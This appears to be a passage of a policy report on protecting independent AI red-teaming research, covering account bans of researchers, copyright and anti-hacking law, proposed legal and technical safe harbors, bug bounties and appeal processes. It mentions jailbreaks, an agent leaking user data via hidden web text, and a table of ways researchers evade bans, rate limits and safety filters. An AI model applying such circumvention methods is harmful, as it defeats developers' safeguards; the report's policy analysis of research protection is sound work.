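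It is often hard to prove that a request is malicious. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, changing some code or building a website, that could be innocent or part of an attack. OpenAI has to look at the context to tell which, and a researcher's context can look suspicious because she may send hundreds of variations of a forbidden request, as a persistent attacker does.

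Developers can't believe everyone who claims to be a researcher. In August 2026, OpenAI banned a group of accounts that it said belonged to a pro-Russia operation. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the operation included an Israel-based think tank that used real researchers' names. An exemption for anyone with an academic name and a plausible website would have been easy to abuse.

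Real researchers can also be dangerous. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had cut off a group of researchers whose behavior had raised alarms, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. If the suspicion was right, a developer should stop such users quickly. But the bioweapon research was only "possible", and outsiders depend heavily on Anthropic's account of what the researchers were doing.

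Enforcement can be accurate overall and still end a lot of research. Suppose 10,000 accounts repeatedly try to get around a chatbot's safeguards, and 100 of them belong to good-faith researchers. If the developer closes all 10,000, it will be right 99% of the time, but it will also have stopped all the researchers.

For pathogens and malware, a developer could reasonably accept that result for a while, because people might die if it delayed. The argument is weaker for the psychologist. Her conversations look like those of a teenager in danger, so the chatbot should stop giving harmful advice. But the developer can interrupt a conversation without closing the account, and it has time to ask her what she is doing.

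### Researchers who lost their accounts

The best-documented case at an AI company involves Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Reid Southen, a film artist, found that the generator could produce near copies of images from well-known movies. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the results in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2024 as *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*. Midjourney had banned Southen twice after he began to report his findings. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too, without refunding his subscriptions.

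Midjourney also changed its terms to forbid users to "try to violate the intellectual property rights of others", with penalties including legal action. In another clause, it told users that if they knowingly infringed someone's rights and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues saw this as an attempt to deter research on copyright.

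Retaliation is plausible because the bans followed embarrassing results and the new rule covered the kind of test that had produced them. But Midjourney could also have believed that Southen was deliberately generating infringing images, and in a sense he was, because he needed them as evidence. The account of the bans comes from Southen and Marcus, and the company's motive is unproven. This is still the strongest case, because the researcher is named and his findings were published.

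Southen's case is weaker evidence that bans stop research, because he finished the project. Longpre and colleagues, including Southen, say that the suspensions quickly cost hundreds of dollars and that bans on cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. The U.S. Copyright Office was not persuaded, noting that they gave no source for the cost and didn't compare it with a normal research budget. A few hundred dollars is little to a large lab but could stop a student or an artist working alone.

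Account suspensions by the Chinese company Baidu reduced the scope of one study. *Masterkey*, a 2024 paper on automated jailbreaking, tested ChatGPT and other chatbots but left Baidu's Ernie out of its main experiments and ran only a small test on it. This was partly because repeated failed jailbreaks led to account suspensions, which made extensive trials infeasible, and partly because Ernie worked best in Chinese. Readers therefore learned less about how well Ernie resisted attacks than about how well its American rivals did. There is no sign that Baidu was trying to suppress the paper. The suspensions came from an ordinary rule against abuse, and their effect on the study is known only because the paper explains the omission.

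Longpre and colleagues also report suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, but withhold the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. Their report is credible evidence that the suspensions happened, since many of the 23 authors work in the field and put their names to the claim. Without the details, readers can't tell how many suspensions there were, what rules the researchers broke or whether they got their accounts back. Longpre and colleagues add that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, even though many researchers were nervous about testing its models.

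In the most famous suspension of researchers, Facebook disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University's Ad Observatory in August 2021. They were studying political advertising with a browser extension that volunteers installed to share the ads they saw. Facebook had told them to stop in October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election. It said that the extension collected data in breach of its terms and that an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required it to protect users' privacy. The researchers also lost access to Facebook's own tools for studying ads.

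Nobody disputes that Facebook cut off the NYU Ad Observatory researchers, so this evidence is much firmer than anonymous reports, but its reasons are disputed. Facebook suggested that an FTC privacy order left it no choice. An FTC official then wrote to the company that the order did not prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook may still have worried about privacy, especially after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a researcher had passed on data about millions of users, but the order did not require it to cut off the researchers.

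More recent complaints about AI companies are harder to assess. In October 2026, a reverse engineer said that OpenAI had banned him for "Cyber Abuse". A cybersecurity recruiter described a ban on the same grounds in *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*. The recruiter had been pasting in résumés from applicants for red team jobs, and suspected that an automated system had mistaken the applicants' skills for an attack. OpenAI rejected the appeal and said it would not consider another.

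Both complaints are believable, but each rests on one person's story, and OpenAI may have seen other activity that the users didn't mention. The recruiter wasn't doing research on AI. These complaints are reasons to worry about mistakes, but they provide little evidence about whether OpenAI targets its critics.

### Could a developer sue?

A developer could sue a researcher for breaching the terms of service she agreed to. It would usually have to show that the breach caused it a loss, which is difficult if she paid for every query and no real user was hurt. Closing her account is quicker and attracts less attention. A threat to sue can still frighten a researcher who can't afford a lawyer, even if the developer would probably lose.

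The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, is more alarming because it carries criminal penalties. It also allows civil suits against people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. Longpre and colleagues argue that an AI developer could use the Act against researchers who make a model do something unintended, although they acknowledge that lawyers find it complicated to apply the law to such attacks.

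The Supreme Court made it less likely that breaking terms of service violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a person doesn't exceed his authorized access by having an improper purpose for getting information he is allowed to access. He has to enter a part of the computer that is off limits to him. A researcher who enters unusual prompts through her own account has a good argument that she hasn't done that, though the Court left open whether a contract alone can put something off limits.

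A researcher may face more legal risk after a ban. In 2016, a federal appeals court ruled that Power Ventures had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook sent it a letter demanding that it stop. Opening new accounts after a ban, as Southen did, could therefore be riskier under this law than his original tests.

In 2022, the US Department of Justice adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it defines such research as work on security flaws, so it may not cover a study of racial bias or bad medical advice. Deliberately generating certain images can also be a crime in some places, even when the purpose is research.

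When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and alleged that the newspaper had hacked its products to obtain the evidence. Unlike a university lab, the *Times* was an opponent in court with a great deal of money at stake, but its staff had used prompts to find out what the model would reproduce, as a researcher would.

### The copyright exemption

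Researchers also worried about section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, which makes it illegal to get around a technological measure that "effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. Congress passed it in 1998 to combat digital piracy. Because software is copyrighted, security researchers feared that breaking a digital lock to look for bugs would expose them to lawsuits, and they obtained an exemption.

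The Librarian of Congress can grant such exemptions for three years at a time, on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one covering research on bias in generative AI. Supporters included the security company HackerOne, a coalition called the Hacking Policy Council, and a group of academics that included Klyman and Longpre. They asked for the exemption to also cover other kinds of untrustworthy behavior, because they weren't sure the existing exemption for security research would protect someone who showed that a model discriminated.

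Groups representing app makers and copyright owners opposed the petition. They said its wording was so broad that it might cover DVD players with AI features, and that the researchers' real problem was the companies' terms of service. A lawyer for one group warned that the Copyright Office "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability".

The U.S. Copyright Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024, largely because it thought the researchers didn't need one. It considered three barriers that researchers had described:

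| Barrier | How researchers get around it | Why section 1201 probably doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Account login | Open a new account after a ban | The researcher uses a valid password, and most district courts don't count that as circumvention |
| Limit on the number of queries | Wait longer between queries, or change internet address | Waiting obeys the limit, and the limit asks users to hold back rather than to unlock anything |
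| Safety filters and training | Write a prompt that slips past them | Users need no key to get an answer, and the system handles a jailbreak like any other prompt |

The Office also thought the research would probably count as fair use if a copyright claim arose. It warned that an unnecessary exemption might do harm, because people could conclude that any research outside its terms was illegal. Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, said the decision was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

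Some supporters were pleased with the Copyright Office's reasoning. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the Office's statement that common research techniques don't violate section 1201 by themselves. That seems right, since researchers can now show the Office's detailed argument to a company that threatens them. But a court could disagree, and the Office noted that it wasn't approving of opening new accounts after a ban.

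The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the Copyright Office on exemptions, disagreed on one point. It thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions could break the law, because the developer had trained the model not to reveal them. It supported an exemption. NTIA (2024) also said it had seen many companies use digital locks for purposes unrelated to copyright, including software vendors who resisted research into flaws in their products.

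A developer could therefore still cite NTIA's interpretation in a lawsuit over hidden instructions. A new exemption could resolve the question, though it wouldn't stop a developer from closing an account. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions for the next round closed in August 2026, and supporters of new exemptions must submit their evidence by December 7. If none of the petitions covers AI research, the next opportunity will come about three years later.

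### How many studies never happen?

Supporters of the 2024 petition argued that the law was deterring research. HackerOne (2024) said it had repeatedly seen this in computer security, especially when organizations used the law to avoid bad publicity. HackerOne has long experience of such disputes, but it also runs programs that pay outsiders to find flaws, so it benefits when more companies welcome testers.

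The Hacking Policy Council (2024) argued that the large number of signatures on an open letter calling for better protection of AI research showed a "high likelihood of chilling effect". The signatures are good evidence that many researchers were worried, but much weaker evidence that they dropped any studies, because researchers can sign a letter and still continue their work.

The U.S. Copyright Office said that supporters didn't have to show that a company had threatened to sue anyone, but it noted that they hadn't named any study that a researcher had abandoned because of section 1201. It also listed several jailbreaking studies on closed models that had gone ahead without apparent trouble. NTIA looked at the same record and found the academics' statements about their fears persuasive.

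The Office had to decide only whether one section of copyright law was holding researchers back, and the people seeking the exemption had to prove that it was. A psychologist who gave up her study for fear of losing her account would not have counted as proof. The Office accepted that companies' control of their platforms was inhibiting research, so its decision is weak evidence against a chilling effect.

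The lack of examples is also partly expected, because a study that nobody starts has no results, and the researcher who considered it may never mention it.

The number of suspensions is a poor measure of how much a developer deters research. A developer that suspends three researchers in a year might have tolerated 300 others who ran similar tests, or only five people might have dared to try. The chilling effect is more serious in the second case, but the number of suspensions is the same. If enforcement were harsh enough, suspensions could eventually fall to zero because there would be no researchers left to suspend.

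Testing may be concentrated on Llama because the chilling effect has pushed researchers toward a model they can study more safely. But they might have chosen Llama for its deeper access even if every closed developer had promised not to act against them.

A confidential survey could provide better evidence. It could ask a random sample of researchers, including people who don't work on AI safety, which studies they had dropped in the past year and why. The answers would need to distinguish between fear of a lawsuit, fear of a ban, and a lack of money or time. Researchers could also compare how much testing took place before and after a company changed its rules. If tests of copying by Midjourney fell sharply after the company threatened legal action, while tests of other image generators didn't, the threat would be a likely cause.

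The evidence suggests that fear of losing access deters researchers at least as much as fear of being sued. The academics told the Copyright Office that the risk to their accounts "by itself may dissuade researchers" and that the legal risk adds to the deterrent.

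## Legal and technical safe harbors for research

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two voluntary promises, because a promise not to sue does little for a researcher who mainly fears losing her account. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue good-faith researchers. Under a technical safe harbor, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would restore any account it had suspended because of good-faith research.

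More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter that accompanied the paper. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quoted the letter's two requests: a legal safe harbor that would "indemnify" good-faith research, and independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications, partly so that companies would no longer pick their own evaluators. Indemnifying someone usually means covering their losses, but the wording proposed in the paper wouldn't commit a company to paying anyone's legal bills.

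In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) judged in a memo to the US Congress, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, that few had kept the promise. Some companies rewarded people for finding security bugs, but few protected research on how models behave.

### Promises on both sides

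The paper includes draft wording that a company could adopt. The table shows what each clause would mean for the psychologist.

| Safe harbor | The company's promise | Effect on the psychologist's study |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | It will not threaten or bring legal action over research that follows its rules | She can publish without fearing a letter from its lawyers |
| Legal | It will make no claim that she got around a digital lock | Slipping past a filter can't become a copyright case |
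| Legal | It considers her research authorized under anti-hacking laws | She has permission, which those laws turn on |
| Legal | It waives its terms and usage policy, for the research only | She may pose as a teenager and ask how to hide skipped meals |
| Legal | It will make her good faith known if someone else sues | She gets a useful statement, but no lawyer |
| Technical | It will make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize her account | An automated flag should not end the study |
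| Technical | It will not limit research because the results may hurt the company | It can't turn her down for being critical |
| Technical | It will offer an access program with independent, open and timely review | She gets a decision from someone with less at stake |
| Technical | It will offer a transparent appeal if it restricts her account | She can explain what she was doing |
| Technical | It will restore accounts it penalized for good-faith research | She can finish collecting her data |

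The legal promises are firmer than the first technical one. A company can easily guarantee that it won't sue, because a lawsuit takes a deliberate decision, but its automated filters could still close a researcher's account by mistake.

In return, the researcher would test only the systems the company put in scope, though she could look for any behavior the usage policy forbids. She would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days after the report, or longer if publishing them would break the law. She would also avoid disrupting the service, destroying data, harming other users or deliberately looking at their private information.

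Longpre and colleagues based the legal safe harbor on an earlier proposal for social media research, in which protection depends on how researchers behave. A journalist or an artist could claim it as easily as a professor, and even a famous professor who had sold users' data would get no protection. In a dispute, researchers would have to show, in court if necessary, that they had followed the rules.

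The proposed technical safe harbor departs from this principle. Researchers would register a study in advance, giving their names, institution, API key, timeline and the forbidden topics they meant to explore. When a filter flagged an account, the company would look for a matching registration and could suspend the account if it found none. Otherwise, it would check whether the researcher belonged to a recognized institution, whether her prompts fitted the registered study, and whether she had broken the reporting rules.

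The first check is on who the researcher is. Southen, the film artist whom Midjourney banned, is the only one of the paper's 23 authors listed without an institution, so he might not have qualified. The paper suggests settling the list of institutions in advance and including nonprofits with a record of trusted research, which would help small organizations more than people working alone. Some check on identity is probably unavoidable, because a company that has to act within minutes can't wait to see how an unknown researcher behaves.

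### Who decides what good faith means

By 2024, Meta and Anthropic had promised not to sue some security researchers, but both reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition of a legal safe harbor was to remove that discretion.

Their reason is that the company would be judging a dispute it had an interest in. If the psychologist's results led to bad headlines, the company would decide whether she still deserved protection, and under "sole discretion" it wouldn't have to persuade anyone else. Even if the company never abused this power, she couldn't rely on its promise when planning her study, because she couldn't predict its decision.

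Developers sometimes need to decide quickly and alone whether to suspend an account, but they can take months to consider a lawsuit, and a judge decides the case.

### One suspension under both promises

Suppose the psychologist registers her study, gets the chatbot to explain how to hide skipped meals, and reports this to the developer the next day. She continues her registered plan, and a week later an automated system suspends her account.

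If the developer offers only a legal safe harbor, the researcher needn't worry about a lawsuit over the forbidden prompts, but her account stays closed. She has a week of data from a study that needed two months. When the confidentiality period ends, she can publish the one alarming transcript, but she doesn't have enough data to estimate how often the chatbot gives such advice.

Under a technical safe harbor, the developer finds that the researcher's prompts match her registration and restores her account. If it still has doubts, it can keep the account closed while it contacts her department. With this safe harbor alone, the developer would keep its right to sue, though suing someone whose research it had just accepted as legitimate would look odd.

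With both safe harbors, the researcher gets her account back and can publish without fear of legal action by the developer, but she has still lost the days she spent waiting. Neither safe harbor provides credits for thousands of conversations or a way to see whether the model or a filter produced a refusal.

If a researcher forgot to register, the developer could keep her account closed, but the legal protection would still apply because it depends on her conduct. If she posted working prompts online the day she found them, she would probably lose both the legal and the technical protection.

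### What developers promise now

OpenAI responded first, extending its legal safe harbor in late January 2024 to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the paper. This was an improvement, since its earlier promise had covered only traditional security problems such as break-ins. But the word "academic" left it unclear whether a journalist or an independent artist would qualify. Longpre and colleagues emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy but received no reply.

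It is harder to tell what OpenAI promises today. OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* (2025), last updated that November, welcomes "hackers acting in good faith" but makes no promise about lawsuits. It links to a separate page for the detailed rules of OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws. The 2024 promise may still apply through those rules, so its absence from the policy doesn't show that OpenAI withdrew it. But a researcher would have to look in more than one place to find out whether she was protected from a lawsuit.

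In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a separate bounty for safety problems. It pays for some flaws in AI agents' behavior, such as leaking a user's data when tricked by hidden text on a website, if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI occasionally runs private contests on particular dangers. It may also reward other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear fix. The psychologist's report might qualify as one of these, but she wouldn't know until OpenAI had looked at it.

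Research that is out of scope for a reward may still be allowed, since a company may welcome a report without paying for it. But companies often attach their legal promises to a disclosure program, so those promises may not cover research outside the program's scope.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) contains a promise not to sue, but it excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and gives the company sole discretion over good faith. Anthropic invites people to email reports of jailbreaks but doesn't extend the promise to them. Its bug bounty rules, dated May 7, 2026, keep the same approach.

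Two of the bounty's other rules show how badly security policies can fit research on behavior. Anthropic tells testers not to exploit a flaw beyond the minimum needed to prove that it exists. That is sensible for a database flaw, where one record is enough proof and taking a thousand would be a data breach. But the same rule would stop the psychologist after her first transcript, when she needs thousands of conversations to measure the problem. Anthropic also asks testers to say nothing publicly until it gives written permission, and it sets no deadline for doing so. OpenAI's 2023 bounty rules were similar, but OpenAI aimed to authorize publication within 90 days (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

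Anthropic pays for some jailbreaks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas, meaning jailbreaks that work on many requests. In 2026, Anthropic also opened a program for reporting ways around the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic proposed grading these reports from 0 to 4, mainly by how much a jailbreak would help an attacker. Like the identity checks for cybersecurity and biology, these programs do little for research on everyday harms.

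| Developer | Reports about model behavior | Legal protection for testing model behavior |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety bounty since March 2026, excluding most jailbreaks | Promised for academic safety research in January 2024; absent from the November 2025 disclosure policy |
| Anthropic | By email, plus bounties for some dangerous jailbreaks | Excluded from its promise not to sue |
| Google | Bounty for some attacks on models, excluding jailbreaks (July 2025) | None found in 2024 |
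| Meta | Bounty limited to privacy and security problems (July 2025) | Limited to privacy and security in 2024, at Meta's discretion |
| Cohere | Immediate reporting required (2024) | Stress testing allowed in 2024, with no explicit legal promise |

xAI likewise asks people to email its safety team about jailbreaks, and handles ordinary security bugs through a bounty. In February 2025, Klyman and colleagues found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. Developers have since created more ways to report flaws, but the available policies don't show a matching growth in legal protection. None of the policies described here promises to restore a good-faith researcher's account.

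### A common system for reporting flaws

Researchers also need somewhere to report what they find. In a talk that October, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) described academics who posted flaws on Twitter because they feared that someone else would publish first. Others who had found an attack that might work on several companies' models didn't know whom to tell and had to hunt for individual employees' email addresses.

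Longpre, Klyman and others addressed this problem in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They proposed standard forms for reporting AI flaws and shared rules for researchers. They asked developers to accept reports about a wide range of flaws and to offer legal safe harbors to the people who submit them. They also called for better infrastructure for passing a report to everyone whose systems might be affected.

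If the psychologist's method worked on three chatbots, a shared reporting system would let her fill in one form instead of finding three contact addresses. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic asks people who find a security flaw affecting several AI services to report it to each one separately. A shared system would also make it harder for a company to ignore a report unnoticed, since its rivals would have seen it too. But wider distribution increases the chance of a leak, so reports of the most dangerous flaws would need tighter limits on who could read them.

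### HackerOne's standard promise

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a legal safe harbor for AI research that companies using its bounty programs can adopt. It already offered one for traditional security research. The new version covers good-faith testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broad enough to include a study of AI systems giving bad advice to teenagers.

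A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* makes three commitments. It exempts the research from any terms that would interfere with it. It will not sue the researcher or report her, even if she bypassed technical safeguards. If someone else sues her, the company will make it known, at her request, that she acted in good faith. These commitments closely match the legal half of the 2024 proposal, and HackerOne lists the 2025 paper among the recommendations it followed.

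HackerOne also advises against giving a company sole discretion to decide whether someone acted in good faith. The two sides should try to agree and, if they can't, look to accepted practice. The company also should not remove the protection retroactively. The guidance doesn't name anyone who could settle a disagreement, so if neither side gives way, they might still end up in court.

The statement lacks a technical safe harbor. An exemption from the terms gives a researcher a good argument for keeping her account, but the statement contains no promise to avoid or reverse suspensions. A company that adopted it and never sued anyone could still close the psychologist's account.

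HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor by default for new programs, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Its announcement of the AI version named Anthropic as a customer but didn't name any AI developer that had adopted it. The entry for the AI safe harbor is blank in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bounty rules from May 2026, which suggests Anthropic hadn't adopted it by then. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control through their own programs. Neither company responded to CyberScoop's request for comment.

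Adopting a safe harbor might also protect researchers less than it appears to. HackerOne lists an earlier Anthropic disclosure program, which Anthropic (2026) closed that May, as covered by the older safe harbor. Yet the program's rules gave Anthropic "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which HackerOne advises against. Anthropic could therefore have applied its own rules to a researcher who had relied on HackerOne's listing.

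### The European code and proposals in the United States

The European Union has gone further than the US, although mainly for evaluators whom companies accept. Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risks, meaning dangers on a very large scale. They must give those evaluators adequate access, which can include token probabilities, the model's reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards.

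A company is exempt from using outside evaluators if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exemption could become a loophole if a company made its terms so unattractive that qualified evaluators refused them.

The code's measure on monitoring models after release also includes something close to both safe harbors. Signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days, which is about six weeks, compared with the usual 90 days.

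The code protects evaluators' accounts, shields evaluators from lawsuits, and limits how long a company can delay the release of unfavorable findings. But signatories choose the evaluators, using criteria they publish, and the access is for studying systemic risks, so the psychologist would probably not qualify. Meta has also declined to sign the code.

In the United States, most of the effort has gone into proposals. In 2024, Klyman and colleagues asked Congress to build on two measures. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill with a safe harbor for research on social media, would probably not cover AI services, they thought, so they asked Congress to add them. They also proposed expanding a bounty that a defense law had required the Pentagon to create for security flaws in the AI models it was adopting. Extending the bounty to unsafe behavior would have encouraged research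 on those models but wouldn't have protected someone testing an ordinary chatbot.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects certain employees of AI developers who report serious dangers. It doesn't give outside researchers a safe harbor, so a researcher who relies on a company's promise needs to know how much protection that promise gives.

### Could attackers hide behind a safe harbor?

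The most serious objection to a safe harbor is that attackers would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on a person's conduct, so someone who used a model to commit fraud would lose it. They also argue that the safe harbor wouldn't change a company's duty to stop abuse. Klyman and colleagues add that foreign adversaries will look for flaws whether or not honest researchers do.

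This reply is convincing for the legal safe harbor. The possibility that OpenAI might sue over a breach of its terms doesn't deter a ransomware gang, so the gang gains nothing from a promise not to sue honest researchers.

The argument is less convincing for the technical safe harbor, because suspending an account can stop an attack in progress, while a judgment about conduct comes afterward. An attacker who stole a biologist's identity and registered a plausible study might gain several days of access. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are hard to tell from attackers and that companies may need to review exemptions in advance.

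Registration could make the problem much smaller. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 accounts that tried to get around a chatbot's safeguards belonged to good-faith researchers. Suppose 80 of those researchers had registered, along with 20 attackers. The developer could close the other 9,900 accounts immediately and examine the 100 forms by hand. Four out of five forms would come from real researchers, compared with one in a hundred of all the accounts. The 20 researchers who hadn't registered would still lose their accounts, and the 20 attackers might gain some time.

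Klyman and colleagues go too far when they write that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks". OpenAI's models acted on real outside systems during evaluations by testing partners, and a published jailbreak can help people who could not have found it themselves. The benefits may well outweigh these risks, especially for tests like the psychologist's. The 2024 paper is more careful, acknowledging that the trade-off needs more evidence and that it does not fully answer the counterarguments.

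A sensible compromise is to vary the technical safe harbor by subject. For studies of bias or bad advice, a company could leave registered accounts open while it asked questions. For studies of pathogens or malware, it could suspend accounts first and promise a quick review. The legal safe harbor could stay the same for both.

### What a company's promise can't cover

The boundaries of good-faith research are often unclear. Longpre described the proposed rules as verifiable, and some are. A company can check whether a researcher reported a flaw before publishing it. It can't check her motives as easily, and people may honestly disagree about whether a study risked harming anyone. HackerOne advises researchers to ask before doing anything doubtful. Asking could prevent misunderstandings, but it also gives the company a chance to discourage a study it doesn't want done. Researchers may also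 get no answer, as when OpenAI didn't reply to the authors' email.

A company can also withdraw its promise. Anthropic reserves the right to change its disclosure policy at any time, although the old version still covers flaws that researchers have already reported. A researcher halfway through an eight-week study who has not yet reported anything lacks that protection. Companies could fix this by promising that the rules in force when a study begins will apply until it ends.

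A court might enforce a company's promise if a researcher had relied on it, but the researcher would need a lawyer to find out. A statute would be more dependable. Klyman and colleagues reported that several companies had said they wouldn't change their policies until the government made them, and that corporate lawyers tend to avoid risks the law doesn't require them to take. Both suggest that voluntary safe harbors will spread slowly.

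A company can't fully protect a researcher from legal action by others. Its permission could help her against a hacking charge, but not if prosecutors charged her with generating illegal images. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue clear guidance and, where appropriate, safe harbors of their own.

Other companies and individuals can also sue. If a researcher made an image generator reproduce a film character, the developer's promise not to sue wouldn't bind the studio that owned the character. Similarly, a researcher testing a chatbot on another company's website might need permission from both that company and the developer, because the developer can waive only its own rights.

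Safe harbors don't provide deeper access. A researcher who needs token probabilities, an unreleased model or the company's records gains little from a promise that her ordinary account is safe. Longpre and colleagues accept this, and describe the technical safe harbor as a precondition for making every other kind of access fairer. It would most help people who can already run their tests but are afraid to, such as a student with a paid account and no contacts at the company.

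## Appeals and public registers of access decisions

That student would still need a way to challenge the company if it closed his account by mistake or turned down his application. Two remedies would leave such decisions with the developer but hold it accountable for them. A researcher could appeal an individual decision, and outsiders could look for patterns across hundreds of decisions in an access register, a public list of applications and what the company did with them.

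### What a working appeal needs

If a developer suspends the psychologist's account three weeks into her eight-week study, she needs notice of the suspension, a reason specific enough to answer, and instructions for appealing. "You violated our usage policy" doesn't help much, because she already knows that the policy forbids her prompts. If the company named the conversations that caused the problem, she could show that they belonged to her study. She also needs a deadline for the company's answer and a reviewer who didn't make the original decision and has the power to restore her account.

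In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed letting suspended researchers appeal, ideally to an impartial, independent reviewer who would apply published criteria within a fair time, such as 30 days. Checking with a researcher's department would probably expose most impostors.

Thirty days is more than half of an eight-week study, and the developer might retire the model in the meantime. For low-risk subjects, the developer could reopen the account within a few days and finish the review afterward. It could also extend the researcher's credits by the length of the suspension.

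Appeals against rejected applications are harder to design. If a program has credits for 50 researchers and the 51st wins her appeal, the company has to fund another place or take one from someone else. Reconsidering every close decision would mean judging the whole round twice. A practical appeal would cover errors the applicant can point to, such as a reviewer missing her university affiliation. It wouldn't help much if the reviewer understood her proposal but disliked what it might find.

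Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies unwilling to let outsiders choose researchers should publish their selection criteria and outcomes, answer each applicant within a set time and justify each decision. They concede that this wouldn't create more credits, but they think researchers could then put collective pressure on a company that restricted legitimate work. EU law on online platforms already provides for reasoned decisions and mediation when researchers request data.

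### The appeals developers offer now

Developers offer an appeal when they close an account but generally not when they reject an application:

| Decision | What the researcher hears | Who reviews an appeal | Deadline for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI closes an account | An email, which OpenAI says includes the reason | An OpenAI team | None |
| Anthropic bans an account | A notice at login; the help page lists general grounds | Anthropic's Safeguards team | None |
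| OpenAI refuses research credits | An email, with no promise of reasons | No appeal described | None |
| Anthropic refuses AI for Science credits | No individual reply | Nobody; the decision is "final and binding" | None |
| OpenAI refuses an individual cyber access | An on-screen message | Nobody; Support can't override the decision | None |
| Anthropic refuses cyber access | An email | No appeal described; applicants can reapply after seven days | None |

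OpenAI has at least anticipated the psychologist's problem in its research credits FAQ, which includes a question from a researcher who thinks the company banned her because of her research. OpenAI answers that researchers must follow the usage policy like everyone else, and that anyone suspended in error should appeal through the help center. Researchers therefore have no separate appeals process.

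To appeal a ban at Anthropic, a user logs in and fills out a form, and Anthropic says its Safeguards team can then investigate. The same team designs the detection systems and enforces the usage policy. A different member of the team may handle the appeal, and if software imposed the ban, the appeal may be the first time a person looks at the case, but Anthropic doesn't promise either. Anthropic lets people banned from its consumer plans export their data, with limits that depend on the violation, so the psychologist might at least save her first three weeks of conversations.

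Anthropic also publishes how many appeals succeed. The first column below comes from an earlier report by Anthropic and the second from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026):

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

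These figures show that reviewers sometimes restore accounts. It's unclear why the success rate tripled. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, reviewed appeals more carefully, or heard from a different mix of users. The totals also don't separate researchers from other users, so they would look much the same whether Anthropic had rejected or granted every appeal from a good-faith researcher. If the appeal form had a box for researchers to tick, Anthropic could publish figures for their appeals too.

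Some OpenAI users doubt that anyone reads their appeals. In *Account Deactivated*, a user complained that OpenAI was denying appeals without explanation after a bug had closed accounts. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that a known issue had wrongly closed some accounts, and told people who were still locked out to open a support ticket. *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, written by a recruiter, reports that other users quoted the same rejection sentence in unrelated cases. Companies that handle many appeals use standard wording even when a person decides, so the repetition doesn't prove that nobody read the appeal, though a specific reason would have settled the question.

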